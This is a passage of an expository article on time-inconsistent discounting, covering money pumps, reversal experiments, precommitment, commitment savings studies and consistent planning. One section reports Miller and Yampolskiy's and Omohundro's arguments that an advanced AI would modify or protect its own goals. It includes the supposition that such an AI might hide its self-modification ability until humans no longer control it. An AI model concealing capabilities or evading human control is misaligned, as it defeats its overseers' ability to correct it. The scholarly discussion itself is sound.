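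The agent accepts the first offer only because it does not foresee that it will want to switch back. A sophisticated agent foresees the second trade, so it refuses the first offer and pays nothing. Accepting would lead to 95 dollars on day 30, worth 13.57 dollars on day 0 before subtracting the 50-cent fee, whereas refusing leads to 100 dollars on day 30, worth 14.29 dollars on day 0. The sophisticated agent's preferences still reverse, so avoiding exploitation does not require time-consistency.

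Philosophers have discussed the same reply for cyclic preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* answers it with a series of trades designed to exploit even someone who foresees where they lead. That argument does not carry over directly to a discounting agent because it requires cyclic preferences, and each self of the agent ranks plans by a weighted sum, which cannot produce a cycle.

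In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) calculates how much a trader can take from a naive agent who consumes over three days. The agent starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for the three days, and has logarithmic utility, beta = 1/2 and delta = 1. The trader first offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 in exchange. The agent judges this as good as what it has, because it wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3 and expects to keep them. On day 2 it would rather have more at once, so it trades the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. It ends up consuming 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than it started with.

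The trader keeps about 0.17 units from each exchange. If the agent is sophisticated, the trader's best option is to leave it with 3, 2 and 1. Competition between traders also protects the naive agent, because the first offer improves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 and the second returns the agent to 3, 2 and 1. The agent therefore loses nothing by changing its mind.

In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result for competitive markets that holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading has costs, this kind of exploitation is plausible only if people mispredict their own behaviour.

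Selden and Wei point out that the theorem assumes that consumers correctly expect future prices, and that satisfaction on one day does not depend on consumption on another. Laibson and Yariv themselves found an example, without the second assumption, in which even a sophisticated consumer in a competitive market loses wealth through trading. The exploitation argument is therefore strongest against a naive agent that deals with a single trader who knows its discount function, and it has little bearing on agents that can predict their own future choices.

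### How often people and animals reverse their choices

Much of the evidence for changing discount factors comes from questions that people answer on a single day. *Exponential discounting anomalies*, by Collins, describes a study in which people said how much money later would be as good as 15 dollars now. The median answers were 30 dollars for a delay of three months, 60 for one year and 100 for three years, which imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. In Keren and Roelofsma (1995), 82 per cent of people chose a smaller immediate payment over a larger one four weeks later, but only 37 per cent chose the smaller payment when both were delayed by a further 26 weeks.

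These answers show that the people's discounting was not stationary on the day they answered, but not that anyone would later change a plan. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) explain why in *Four days later in Cincinnati*. A teenager who wants to buy a birthday present in three weeks may prefer 100 dollars now to 110 in four weeks, yet prefer 110 dollars in 30 weeks to 100 in 26. By week 26 the birthday is long past, so he has no reason to switch to the 100 dollars.

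Doubt about payment can produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks a promised payment has only an 85 per cent chance of arriving will prefer 100 dollars in cash to a promise of 110, which is worth 93.50 on average. If both payments are promises, the doubt affects them equally and the larger one is better. If the promise still seems reliable after 26 weeks, the person has more reason to trust the later payment too, and can wait as planned.

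A proper test of time-consistency requires asking the same people again once the earlier reward is close. In an early experiment of this kind, Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme a sum of money on Friday or 25 per cent more on the following Monday. The patients chose several days ahead and could revise their choice on the Friday. The most common change was from the larger payment to the immediate one. But patients who knew they could revise their first choice may have given it little thought.

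Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used nearly the same design with 38 business students and found the opposite. Most of the students who changed their minds switched to the larger, later payment. Read and colleagues suggest that discussion within each group might explain both results, since recovering addicts would probably urge one another in a different direction than business students would.

They therefore ran two experiments by email, in which people made their choices alone and had no reason to think that the first choice was provisional. People switched to the sooner payment as often as to the later one. Hyperbolic discounting predicts more switches to the sooner payment, so these experiments do not support it for choices about money.

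Experiments with food have found clearer reversals. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose between fruit and junk food a week in advance and again just before eating. Most people changed their choice, almost always from fruit to junk food. The cause is still unclear, because discounting explains the switch only if junk food brings more of its pleasure early and more of its harm late. A change of mind caused by learning can also look like a reversal. In a 1984 study of childbirth, many women who had planned to do without anaesthesia asked for it during labour, but nearly all of them were first-time mothers, who may not have known how painful it would be.

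Halevy's experiments separated the possible causes of inconsistency by asking people to choose between two payments in the near future, between two in the distant future, and between the distant two again once they had become near. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent. About half of the inconsistent ones had stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain their reversals, and their preferences must have changed in some other way between the two dates.

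Money may also be a poor test, since people need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) had people divide tedious computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and again on the earlier date. They found very little bias towards the present for money, but considerably more for this work. A meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) covered 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly with the type of reward, and there were signs that researchers selectively reported larger biases. Many of these estimates come from choices made on a single day, so they are weaker evidence that people abandon their plans than the repeated choices about work.

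Animals cannot report their plans, but experimenters can observe what they do to avoid a later choice. According to the psychiatrist Ainslie, pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to keep them from later switching to a smaller, sooner reward. An animal that always preferred the sooner reward would have no reason to use one.

### Whose loss it is

Lattimore and Hutter define regret using the first self's valuation. When the hyperbolic agent takes 100 dollars on day 30 instead of 110 on day 31, the outcome is worse by 0.99 in the day-0 self's valuation but better by 8.33 in the day-30 self's. Calling it a loss gives the first self's valuation priority, and nothing in a discount matrix justifies that.

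O'Donoghue and Rabin instead use a long-run view, which leaves out beta and so treats all four Saturdays alike. By that standard, the naive person ends up 10 worse off than necessary and the sophisticated person 2 worse off. The standard is reasonable if beta represents a temptation the person would rather not have, but no self uses it when acting. Callender goes further and argues that discounting at a changing rate is often rational, in which case departing from the long-run view need not be a mistake.

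Some outcomes are worse by every self's valuation, so calling them losses does not require choosing between selves. For example, if the agent that never stops had stopped at step 2, its first two selves would each have gained 2/3 and no other self would have lost anything. The naive agent that ends with less on all three days also has such an outcome.

Such losses can occur without naivety or a dishonest trader. Laibson describes a sophisticated agent with the same beta of 1/2 that starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3 and trades in a competitive market. The first self buys more for day 1, knowing that the second self will shift consumption from day 3 to day 2, and the agent ends with 3, 2 and 1. The first self values this at 1.445, compared with 1.466 for the original amounts. The second and third selves are also worse off, because consumption is unchanged on day 2 and lower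 on day 3.

The sum of the selves' values depends on an arbitrary scale, so it can't settle the cases in which they disagree. Multiplying one self's weights by ten leaves all its choices unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the sum. If no self has special authority, the choice between 100 and 110 dollars remains a conflict of interest between them. The naive agent still makes one error, predicting on day 0 that it will wait.

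## Precommitment

The sophisticated agent in the dollar example can get the 110 dollars instead of the 100 if it finds a way to make its later self wait.

In precommitment, an agent first chooses a whole policy using only its first self's discount function. It then changes the situation of its later selves so that they follow that policy. Strotz, who named the strategy, allowed for either permanently removing the other options or arranging a penalty for choosing them.

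### What it is worth to bind oneself

To the first self, commitment is worth the value it assigns to the precommitted policy minus the value it assigns to what would otherwise happen. In the dollar example this is 15.28 − 14.29 = 0.99 dollars, so the agent would pay up to that much on day 0 to bind itself. An agent with a constant discount factor would pay nothing because it will keep its plan anyway, and neither would a naive agent pay anything, because it wrongly expects to keep its plan.

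The amount the agent would pay to commit rises to about 1.19 dollars around day 15, then falls to zero on day 25, when the agent is indifferent between the two payments. After that, the agent would pay to stay uncommitted. By day 30 it would pay up to 8.33 dollars to escape a commitment that was worth 99 cents to it a month earlier, so a friend who promises to hold the money but would release it for 5 dollars would not keep the agent committed.

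The same figure determines how large a penalty must be. A fine of 10 dollars for taking the early payment makes the agent wait, so the agent never pays it. With a fine of 5 dollars, the agent still takes the 100 dollars, pays the fine and keeps 95, which is worth 13.57 on day 0. That is less than it would have had with no fine. An agent that knows it is impatient but underestimates how impatient it is can therefore harm itself by agreeing to a penalty.

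Strotz found examples of commitment in ordinary life. He had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Christmas Clubs, which were savings plans for the holidays, attracted customers despite their low returns. Strotz expected people to regret such commitments later, at least for a moment, because a commitment they never regretted would have had no purpose.

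### Commitment against flexibility

Strotz asked why people do not bind themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

Even a small risk can make it better for the agent not to bind itself. Suppose its car may break down on day 30. If it does, 100 dollars that day would be worth twice as much as usual, and money on day 31 would come too late to help with the breakdown. Binding itself to wait is still worth 15.28 on day 0. Staying free is worth 14.29 if the car runs and 28.57 if it breaks down, so staying free is the better choice once the chance of a breakdown reaches 7 per cent.

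A contract with an exception for breakdowns would solve this problem, but only if someone else could check whether the car had broken down. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the case in which nobody else can. A person divides an amount y between consumption now, c, and consumption later, k. Just before choosing, the person privately learns θ, a number with an average of 1 that represents how much they need money now.

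The earlier self, who sets the rules before θ is known, wants to maximise the average of

θ × U(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure satisfaction now and later. The later self, who does the choosing, maximises

θ × U(c) + β × W(k)

with β below 1, as in quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The two selves agree about the need and disagree only about how much the future matters. The earlier self can remove any of the possible divisions of the money, and the later self then picks from those that remain. The problem is to find the best set to leave.

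Suppose the person has 100 dollars, satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, and θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The earlier self wants to spend 44.4 dollars now if the need is low and 54.5 if it is high. If β is 0.9, the earlier self can get exactly this by allowing only those two amounts. The later self always wants to spend somewhat more than the earlier self would like, but when the need is low, 54.5 is so far above what the later self wants that it picks 44.4.

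This works as long as β is at least 0.82. For β between 0.67 and 0.82, offering two different divisions is still best, but they can't both be ideal. Below 0.67, which is the ratio of the low need to the high need, the earlier self should allow only one division, here 50 now and 50 later. To stop a very impatient self from falsely claiming a high need, the larger immediate amount would have to come with such a large later sacrifice that the earlier self would not want that option chosen even when the need was real.

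Amador and colleagues find that when there are many possible levels of need, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving that binds the people with the greatest needs. The table shows the rule for needs spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, with β = 0.9. The person must save at least 47.8 dollars and is otherwise free to choose.

| Need θ | Spending the earlier self wants | Spending if free to choose | Spending under the rule |
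|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 0.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| 1.1 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| 1.2 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 |

This is because a later self with need θ ranks the options exactly as the earlier self would if the need were θ/β. When θ is 0.9, the later self wants what the earlier self would approve for a need of 1.0, and needs of 1.0 occur. When θ is above 1.08, the later self wants more than the earlier self would approve even for the greatest possible need, 1.2. Letting later selves with needs this high choose different amounts has no benefit, because they would all overspend.

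The best limit starts to bind below 1.08, at the θ for which θ/β equals the average need of everyone at or above that θ. In this example, that θ is 0.98. Everyone above it spends what the earlier self would choose for the group's average need. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the person with the greatest need gets less than the earlier self would have wished. As β falls, the minimum rises, and when β is 0.8 or below, the rule leaves no choice.

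The best rule is a minimum alone if and only if large needs do not become rare too quickly. For β = 0.9, a 1 per cent increase in θ must not reduce the density of people at that level by more than about 11 per cent. If the density falls faster than this, the earlier self can do better by also prohibiting a range of middle amounts. Some people who would have chosen from that range then spend less and others spend more, but when the density falls steeply, most of them spend less.

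A person can impose such a minimum without the state's help by putting part of the money into an asset that pays the same return but cannot be sold until later. Amador and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of periods, provided that the need in one period gives no information about the need in the next. Halac and Yared drop that condition in a study of governments that are biased towards spending now and face persistent economic shocks.

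### Do people who need commitment choose it?

If people know they are inconsistent, some should accept restrictions that bring no other benefit. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. Their savings account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, but customers could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank made documented exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves away from the area. No customer used an exception in the first six months.

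The researchers randomly assigned half of the bank's customers in the study to be offered the account. A quarter received a visit that encouraged them to save in ordinary accounts, and a quarter received nothing. Before the offers, interviewers asked 1,777 of these customers to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, and 20 per cent were less patient. The researchers regard the second pattern as mostly noise, so some of the first probably is too.

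Of the 710 people who received an offer, 202 opened an account. Women who were more patient about the distant choice were 15.8 percentage points more likely to accept than other women, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The difference for men was 4.6 points and was not significant. The researchers suggest that women in the region, who usually manage the household's money, may be more aware of their own inconsistency and have more reason to act on it.

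After a year, people who had received an offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than those who had received nothing. This difference was about 8 US dollars, or 80 per cent of their earlier savings, and was again significant at the 10 per cent level. The gain in average savings over the group that received only encouragement was not statistically significant, although people with an offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely than that group to have increased their savings at all. Half of the new accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The restriction seems to have helped a minority of customers a good deal and many of the others very little.

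Banks and researchers have since tried many other versions. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Bulletin* (2021) reviews twelve randomised evaluations of twenty-one commitment savings products and concludes that no single design suits everyone.

Accepting a restriction is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered people contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too seldom, and others that penalised them for going too often. Neither kind could earn them any money. Someone who knows they tend to skip exercise has a reason to accept only the first kind. But about half of the people who accepted contracts for more visits also accepted contracts for fewer.

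In a separate task, Carrera and colleagues also measured how inconsistent the experiment's 1,248 participants were and how inconsistent they believed themselves to be. Neither measure was strongly related to who accepted a contract. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. If people had wanted the contracts because they understood their inconsistency, demand should have risen, unless they now realised that they would break the contract and pay the penalty.

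Carrera and colleagues found that the contracts significantly increased exercise. But their model of the participants' choices implies that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that a subsidy for each visit would have achieved the same change in behaviour more efficiently. They attribute part of the demand for the contracts to mistaken beliefs and to people's uncertainty about what a contract was worth to them.

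A saver who never added to the locked account lost little, while a gym member who missed the target paid a penalty. The savings experiment linked accepting a commitment to a measure of inconsistency, but only weakly and among women. The gym experiment measured inconsistency more directly and found almost no link, so accepting a commitment is not good evidence by itself that someone is a sophisticated agent.

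### Pigeons and a learning model

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in 1972, and Ainslie in 1974, tested how pigeons use commitment devices. The pigeons first learned to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The experimenters then added an earlier step at which a pigeon could remove the small reward from the choice. Some pigeons that usually took the small reward when it was available removed it at the earlier step. They did so more often when more time separated that step from the choice.

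In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) asked what kind of learning program would precommit. Their simulated agent starts at P and can go to either C or N, each 100 steps away. At C, it chooses between a reward of 10 after 1 step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps. At N, only the reward of 50 is available, also after 50 steps.

The table shows the values under hyperbolic discounting with weight 1/(1 + t).

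| Reward | Delay from C | Value at C | Delay from P | Value at P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.00 | 101 | 0.098 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.98 | 150 | 0.331 |

The small reward is worth about five times as much as the large one at C, but the large one is worth more than three times as much as the small one at P. The agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the values, so at C it takes the small reward about five times out of six. Going to C is therefore worth 0.136 at P, and going to N is worth 0.331. The formula predicts that the agent will choose N over C by 2.4 to 1. In the simulation, the agent chose the small reward at C by 5.2 to 1 and N at P by 2.3 to 1.

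Most learning programs cannot produce this behaviour. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the agent stores one value for each state. After every step, it moves the value of the state it left closer to the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of arriving at C must lie between the values of its two options. If the small reward is worth more at C, then C is worth more than N, which offers only the large one. Discounting both values over the same 100 steps does not change which is larger, so the agent goes to C. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested three earlier models of hyperbolic discounting that store values in this way, and none of them precommitted.

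Their own agent consists of 1,000 sub-agents, each with its own constant discount factor between 0 and 1. Each sub-agent learns its own values, and the agent acts on their average, which approximates hyperbolic discounting. At C, impatient sub-agents strongly influence the average. For example, a sub-agent with a factor of 0.5 values the small reward at 5 and the large one at almost nothing. But at P, 100 steps earlier, it values both at almost nothing, so it hardly affects the average. For a sub-agent with a factor of 0.99, each reward retains 37 per cent of its value over those 100 steps, and this sub-agent prefers the large one. The average can therefore favour the small reward at C and N at P, even though no single sub-agent reverses its preference.

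The agent learns the value of C from what it actually does there. It therefore acts like a sophisticated agent, even though it never reasons about its own inconsistency or explicitly predicts its later choices. This may be why pigeons can also precommit.

The behaviour is fragile, however. With 100 sub-agents instead of 1,000, the preference for N disappeared under the settings that Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested, although the two average discount curves looked nearly the same. Raising the discount factor of the most patient of the 100 sub-agents from 0.99 to 0.999 restored the preference.

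The model also reproduces the effect of delay on the pigeons, since the agent becomes more willing to remove the small reward as the gap between the two steps grows. It also predicts that agents that discount more steeply are less likely to precommit when the gap is 5 steps but more likely to when it is 100. This is because a steep hyperbolic curve is almost flat at long delays, so the choice then depends on the size of the rewards. Kurth-Nelson and Redish knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction when they published it. They suggest offering people with addictions ways to precommit long before the drug is within reach.

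### Keeping a plan without a device

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that an agent may not need a commitment device. A resolute agent decides on a plan and later carries it out because it decided to. In the dollar example, it would wait for the 110 dollars on day 30 without a contract or a fine and save the 99 cents.

It is hard to explain why the self on day 30 should go along with this. It values the 100 dollars at 8.33 more than the alternative, and nothing prevents it from taking the money. Strotz's objection to following old plans for their own sake assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on the plan it belongs to. McClennen rejected that assumption and held that an agent that can coordinate its choices over time does better than one that treats every choice as a fresh problem.

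His case is most persuasive when coordination helps some selves and harms none, as when the agent that would otherwise never stop keeps to a plan to stop at step 2. It is less persuasive for the single choice between 100 and 110 dollars, because the self on day 30 gives something up and gets nothing in return.

Repetition can supply that return. Ainslie observed in 1975 that a hyperbolic agent may prefer the larger, later reward if its present choice settles a whole series of similar choices, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish report that their model does the same. Suppose the offer of 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow is repeated every week. By its own valuation, the agent loses 8.33 by waiting this week. But it wants its later selves to wait, and their waiting in each of the next eleven weeks is worth 8.86 to it now. If the agent believes that this week's choice settles all twelve, it will wait.

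The belief may be false, because taking the 100 dollars today does not prevent the agent from waiting next week. An agent that notices this can plan to make one exception now and be patient afterwards, but it will notice the same thing next week. Resolute choice therefore needs either a real connection between choices, such as the damage that one lapse does to the agent's confidence in itself, or a reason, independent of the discount function, to honour a plan. Critics reply that an agent with such a reason no longer has the preferences that caused the problem. McClennen's supporters can accept this and still point out that the agent avoids the drawbacks of binding itself.

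### Temptation without a change of plan

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that people may want fewer options even if they would never abandon a plan. In their account, people have preferences over menus, which are sets of options they will choose from later. A tempting option can make a menu worse even for someone who resists it, because resisting takes effort.

Each option has a value u, which reflects what the person wants on reflection, and a temptation value v. The value of a menu is

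the highest u + v on the menu − the highest v on the menu

Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only the salad is worth 10. If both are available, the person chooses the salad, because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7, where 3 is the cost of self-control. The person would pay to have the burger taken off the menu even though they would not eat it. If the burger's temptation value v were 5, they would choose the burger, and the menu would be worth 11 − 5 = 6.

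An experiment could distinguish this account from the discounting account. Removing an option that no later self would choose is worth nothing to a sophisticated agent whose only problem is inconsistent discounting, but it can be worth a good deal to a person for whom self-control takes effort. Most evidence on commitment does not separate the two accounts, because people who accept a restriction may be avoiding either a bad choice or the effort of making a good one. Ashraf and colleagues say their results support either model or both.

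The choice between the two accounts matters less for the design of commitment devices. Amador and colleagues combine them in a model with an added parameter for the cost of self-control. As this parameter grows, the person resists temptation less, and in the limit behaves like the quasi-hyperbolic agent. The optimal rule still includes a minimum level of saving. If β and the cost of self-control are known in advance, the condition for a minimum alone to be optimal is easier to satisfy than before.

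### Whether the first self may bind the others

Precommitment gives the first self what it wants by overruling later selves whose preferences are equally orderly. Strotz doubted that the usual principle of respecting people's choices could settle whether this is right, because there is no single person whose choices we can respect. He asked whether someone should be allowed to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and noted that English and American common law refuses to enforce many contracts of this kind. He also asked who should prevail when the maker of an irrevocable trust later tries to revoke it.

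One reply is that refusing to enforce commitments also favours one self over the others. If nobody enforces the first self's plan, the self that holds the money on day 30 decides, and it takes no account of what the earlier selves wanted. This shows that the objection applies whether or not commitments are enforced, but it does not establish that the first self's plan should prevail.

Strotz suggested trusting a person to divide resources between two dates if both are at least a couple of years away. Mr Smith in 1956 is probably as good a judge as anyone of the relative importance of Mr Smith in 1960 and Mr Smith in 1970, because neither is close enough for him to favour it unduly. Strotz worried about commitments that take effect at once. Someone who buys a used car with nothing to pay for two months is also binding a later self, but for the benefit of the present one.

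In the dollar example, this rule would allow a commitment made well before day 30, when both payments are distant, but would not allow the self on day 30 to borrow against the wages of later selves. The rule assumes that the view from a distance is fairer. This is plausible if the pull of immediate rewards is a distortion, but less so if a person's present circumstances give them reasons that an earlier self could not appreciate. Strotz thought that the ethical questions remained unanswered and might be unanswerable. An agent that combines the objectives of several people with different discount factors faces the same problem, because if it keeps to its original plan, the weights of the first period determine all its later choices.

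### Agents that can rewrite their own discounting

A person can bind a later self only by changing the surroundings that self will face, but a computer program may be able to modify itself directly. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task that people can do, would often have a reason to do so if its discounting were inconsistent.

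Their example is an agent that gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It can rewrite this as

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. As a reward gets one period closer, t falls by one and m rises by one, so the weight stays the same. The agent has tied its weights to calendar dates. Every later self uses the first self's list, which is the condition for time-consistency.

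If the agent in the dollar example makes the corresponding change on day 0, it will rank the two payments on day 30 as it did on day 0, so it will wait. The change also makes the agent steadily more patient. On day 30 it discounts the next day by a factor of 0.972, instead of the 0.833 it would have used otherwise. The change fixes whatever preferences the agent has at the time, so if the agent can first make it only on day 28, it will fix its preference for the 100 dollars.

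An agent's present utility function, including its discount function, determines what it wants to happen, and the agent expects its later selves to use different discount weights and therefore make choices that are worse by its present standard. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if the agent could approve of those choices, its present weights would not be the ones it claims to have. So if it can make its later selves use its present weights using few resources, it should.

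This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must foresee its later choices, since a naive agent sees nothing to fix. It must be able to find and edit its discount function, and it must care about outcomes rather than about keeping its own code unchanged. It must also have a reliable measure of elapsed time, because m depends on one. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that relativity complicates this last requirement. If the agent sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed, less time passes for the copy, and the two may disagree about trade-offs when the copy returns. A later self that dislikes its instructions might travel fast, or move close to a black hole, to change what they require.

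Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent that could make the change might hold back:

- Its designers may have prevented it from altering its utility function, perhaps because they thought they had got the function right.
- It may dislike the change for its own sake, or be unable to make it without giving up another goal.
- It may have other ways to control its later selves. For example, it could reduce their intelligence or the information they receive, so that following the old plan becomes their safest choice. This would be dangerous if they then met a situation that the plan did not cover.
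- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it.
- It may have something more urgent to do. In an extreme case, an agent racing to claim resources in an expanding universe would lose some of them for good with every nanosecond of delay.

The argument resembles a better-known one from 2008 by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He proposed that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their utility functions from change, because an agent that lets its goals change will usually achieve less of what it wants now. He allowed for exceptions when a system deals with other agents. For example, it might gain from giving itself a visible dislike of yielding to blackmail. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception by treating an inconsistent agent's later selves as other agents, whose behaviour it can improve by changing what they want.

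For an agent with sliding discounting, protecting its utility function can mean either keeping the formula 1/(1 + t), in which case its ranking of dated rewards will change as time passes, or keeping the ranking, which requires changing the formula.

Tom Everitt and colleagues made Omohundro's argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent has no reason to swap its goals for easier ones, because the result would be worse by its current utility function. If it has sliding discounting, however, it does have a reason to modify itself, because its current utility function includes its current discount weights. An agent that instead judged each future by the utility function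 it would have then would see no need to fix its discounting, but it might welcome a change to goals that are trivial to satisfy.

These arguments concern idealised agents. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of an inconsistent agent that can pay to make its own preferences consistent. They advise programmers who can choose a system's utility function to choose a time-consistent one. If an inconsistent function were locked in place instead, the agent's preferences would still reverse, and it would still have a reason to restrict its later selves by other means.

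## Consistent planning

An agent that cannot bind its later selves can still take their choices into account, a strategy Strotz called consistent planning. The agent rejects any plan that it would later abandon and looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The strategy matters only when the earlier self also has a choice to make, and in the original dollar example it has none.

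### Working backwards from the last choice

Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own discount function. In their example, the first player weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and the second player weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1. The first player can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and let the second player choose between 3 followed by nothing and 1 followed by 3.

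| Rewards at the three dates | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self likes the rewards 1, 1, 3 best, so a naive agent goes on to the second choice, expecting to be patient there. But the second self values taking the 3 at once at 9 and waiting at 6, so it takes the 3. The first self values that outcome at 5, compared with 9 for the outcome a precommitted agent gets.

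A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, starting with the last choice and working back. It sees that the second self would take the 3, so going on is worth 5 to the first self, not 9. It therefore takes the reward of 4 immediately, which is worth 8 to the first self but leaves the second self with nothing. Foresight makes the first self 3 better off, and a way to bind the second self would add 1 more.

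The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no self gains by changing its own action while the other selves keep to it. This must hold after every history, including those the policy never leads to. Here the policy is to take the 4 and, if the second choice ever comes up, to take the 3. The agent never reaches the second choice, but it takes the 4 because its second self would take the 3. If the second self could be relied on to wait, the first self would do better to pass up the 4.

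If an agent's discounting is time-consistent, its present and future selves do not conflict over plans. Lattimore and Hutter show that the naive, precommitted and equilibrium policies then have the same value for every self.

### A savings problem with three dates

Suppose a person has wealth of 1 to spend over three dates and earns no interest. Satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, beta is 1/2 and delta is 1, so the first self weights the three dates 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The first self's best plan is to spend in proportion to these weights, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A precommitted person follows this plan.

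A naive person also spends 1/2 at date 1. At date 2, the weights on the two remaining dates are 1 and 1/2, so the person spends two thirds of what is left. The actual path is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

A sophisticated person knows that the second self will spend two thirds of whatever it receives. If the first self spends c, its value is

ln c + ½ ln(⅔ × (1 − c)) + ½ ln(⅓ × (1 − c))

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this equals ln c + ln(1 − c) plus a constant, which is highest at c = 1/2. The fractions 2/3 and 1/3 affect only the constant, so the second self's overspending does not change how much the first self saves. The sophisticated person therefore also ends up with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and does not benefit from foresight. The first self would give up about 2.9 per cent of its wealth to have the committed path instead.

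The agreement between the naive and sophisticated paths is an instance of Pollak's 1968 result, which holds for logarithmic satisfaction with any discount function and any number of dates. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, give the share of wealth that each self spends:

1/(1 + the sum of the weights it gives to later dates)

In the example this is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 at date 1 and 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 at date 2.

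### The tangent rule and Pollak's correction

Strotz had reached a different answer. Working in continuous time, he concluded that a consistent planner behaves as if it discounted exponentially, at a constant rate equal to the rate at which its true discount function falls at delay zero. In his view, the rest of the discount function did not affect the planner's behavior.

In his derivation, each self decides how to spread its spending over a short interval, taking as fixed the total for that interval and all later spending. The best spread satisfies the condition from his earlier analysis, λ′/λ = −m′/m, where λ is the discount function and m is marginal utility. As the interval shrinks to zero, only the value of λ′/λ at zero delay matters. Every self applies the same condition at its own date, so marginal utility rises at a constant rate, as it would under geometric discounting.

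The difficulty is that the fixed total prevents each self from choosing how much to leave for later selves, which is the decision that matters in a savings problem. In the three-date example, a version of the tangent rule for separate dates would apply the first step's discount factor of 1/2 to every step, giving spending of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The second self would follow this plan, since it spends two thirds of whatever it receives. But it would also follow 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which the first self prefers, so the rule does not pick the best plan that the person would follow.

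The error can be large over a longer period. Suppose someone with logarithmic satisfaction has savings to spend over ten years and gives a delay of t years the weight 1/(1 + 0.2t). When the dates are very close together, Pollak's result implies that the person spends at a yearly rate equal to wealth divided by the area under the discount function. That area is 5.49, so spending starts at 18.2 per cent of wealth a year. The tangent curve lies below the true one at every later delay, so the area under it is smaller, at 4.32, and the predicted starting rate is 23.1 per cent.

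Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits Pollak with finding the defect and says the attempt to repair it started a long debate about how to define equilibrium between selves. According to the economist Jose Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. Encarnacion found Pollak's procedure ingenious but cumbersome, and proposed a simpler one closer to Strotz's original approach.

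In a footnote, Strotz described the alternative, a version with separate periods in which each self chooses only its own period's consumption. He thought it was more complex and less fruitful than his continuous model, and he had not finished working on it. Lattimore and Hutter's game and most later work on saving use this version.

Strotz also used the tangent rule to explain thrift. He supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents teach them to replace these with a constant rate. On this account, splurges and binges are lapses in which people temporarily revert to their original function. This account of upbringing could be right even though the tangent rule is wrong, because it doesn't require the constant rate to be the tangent one. Strotz himself asked why that should be the appropriate value.

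### How the next self's spending affects saving

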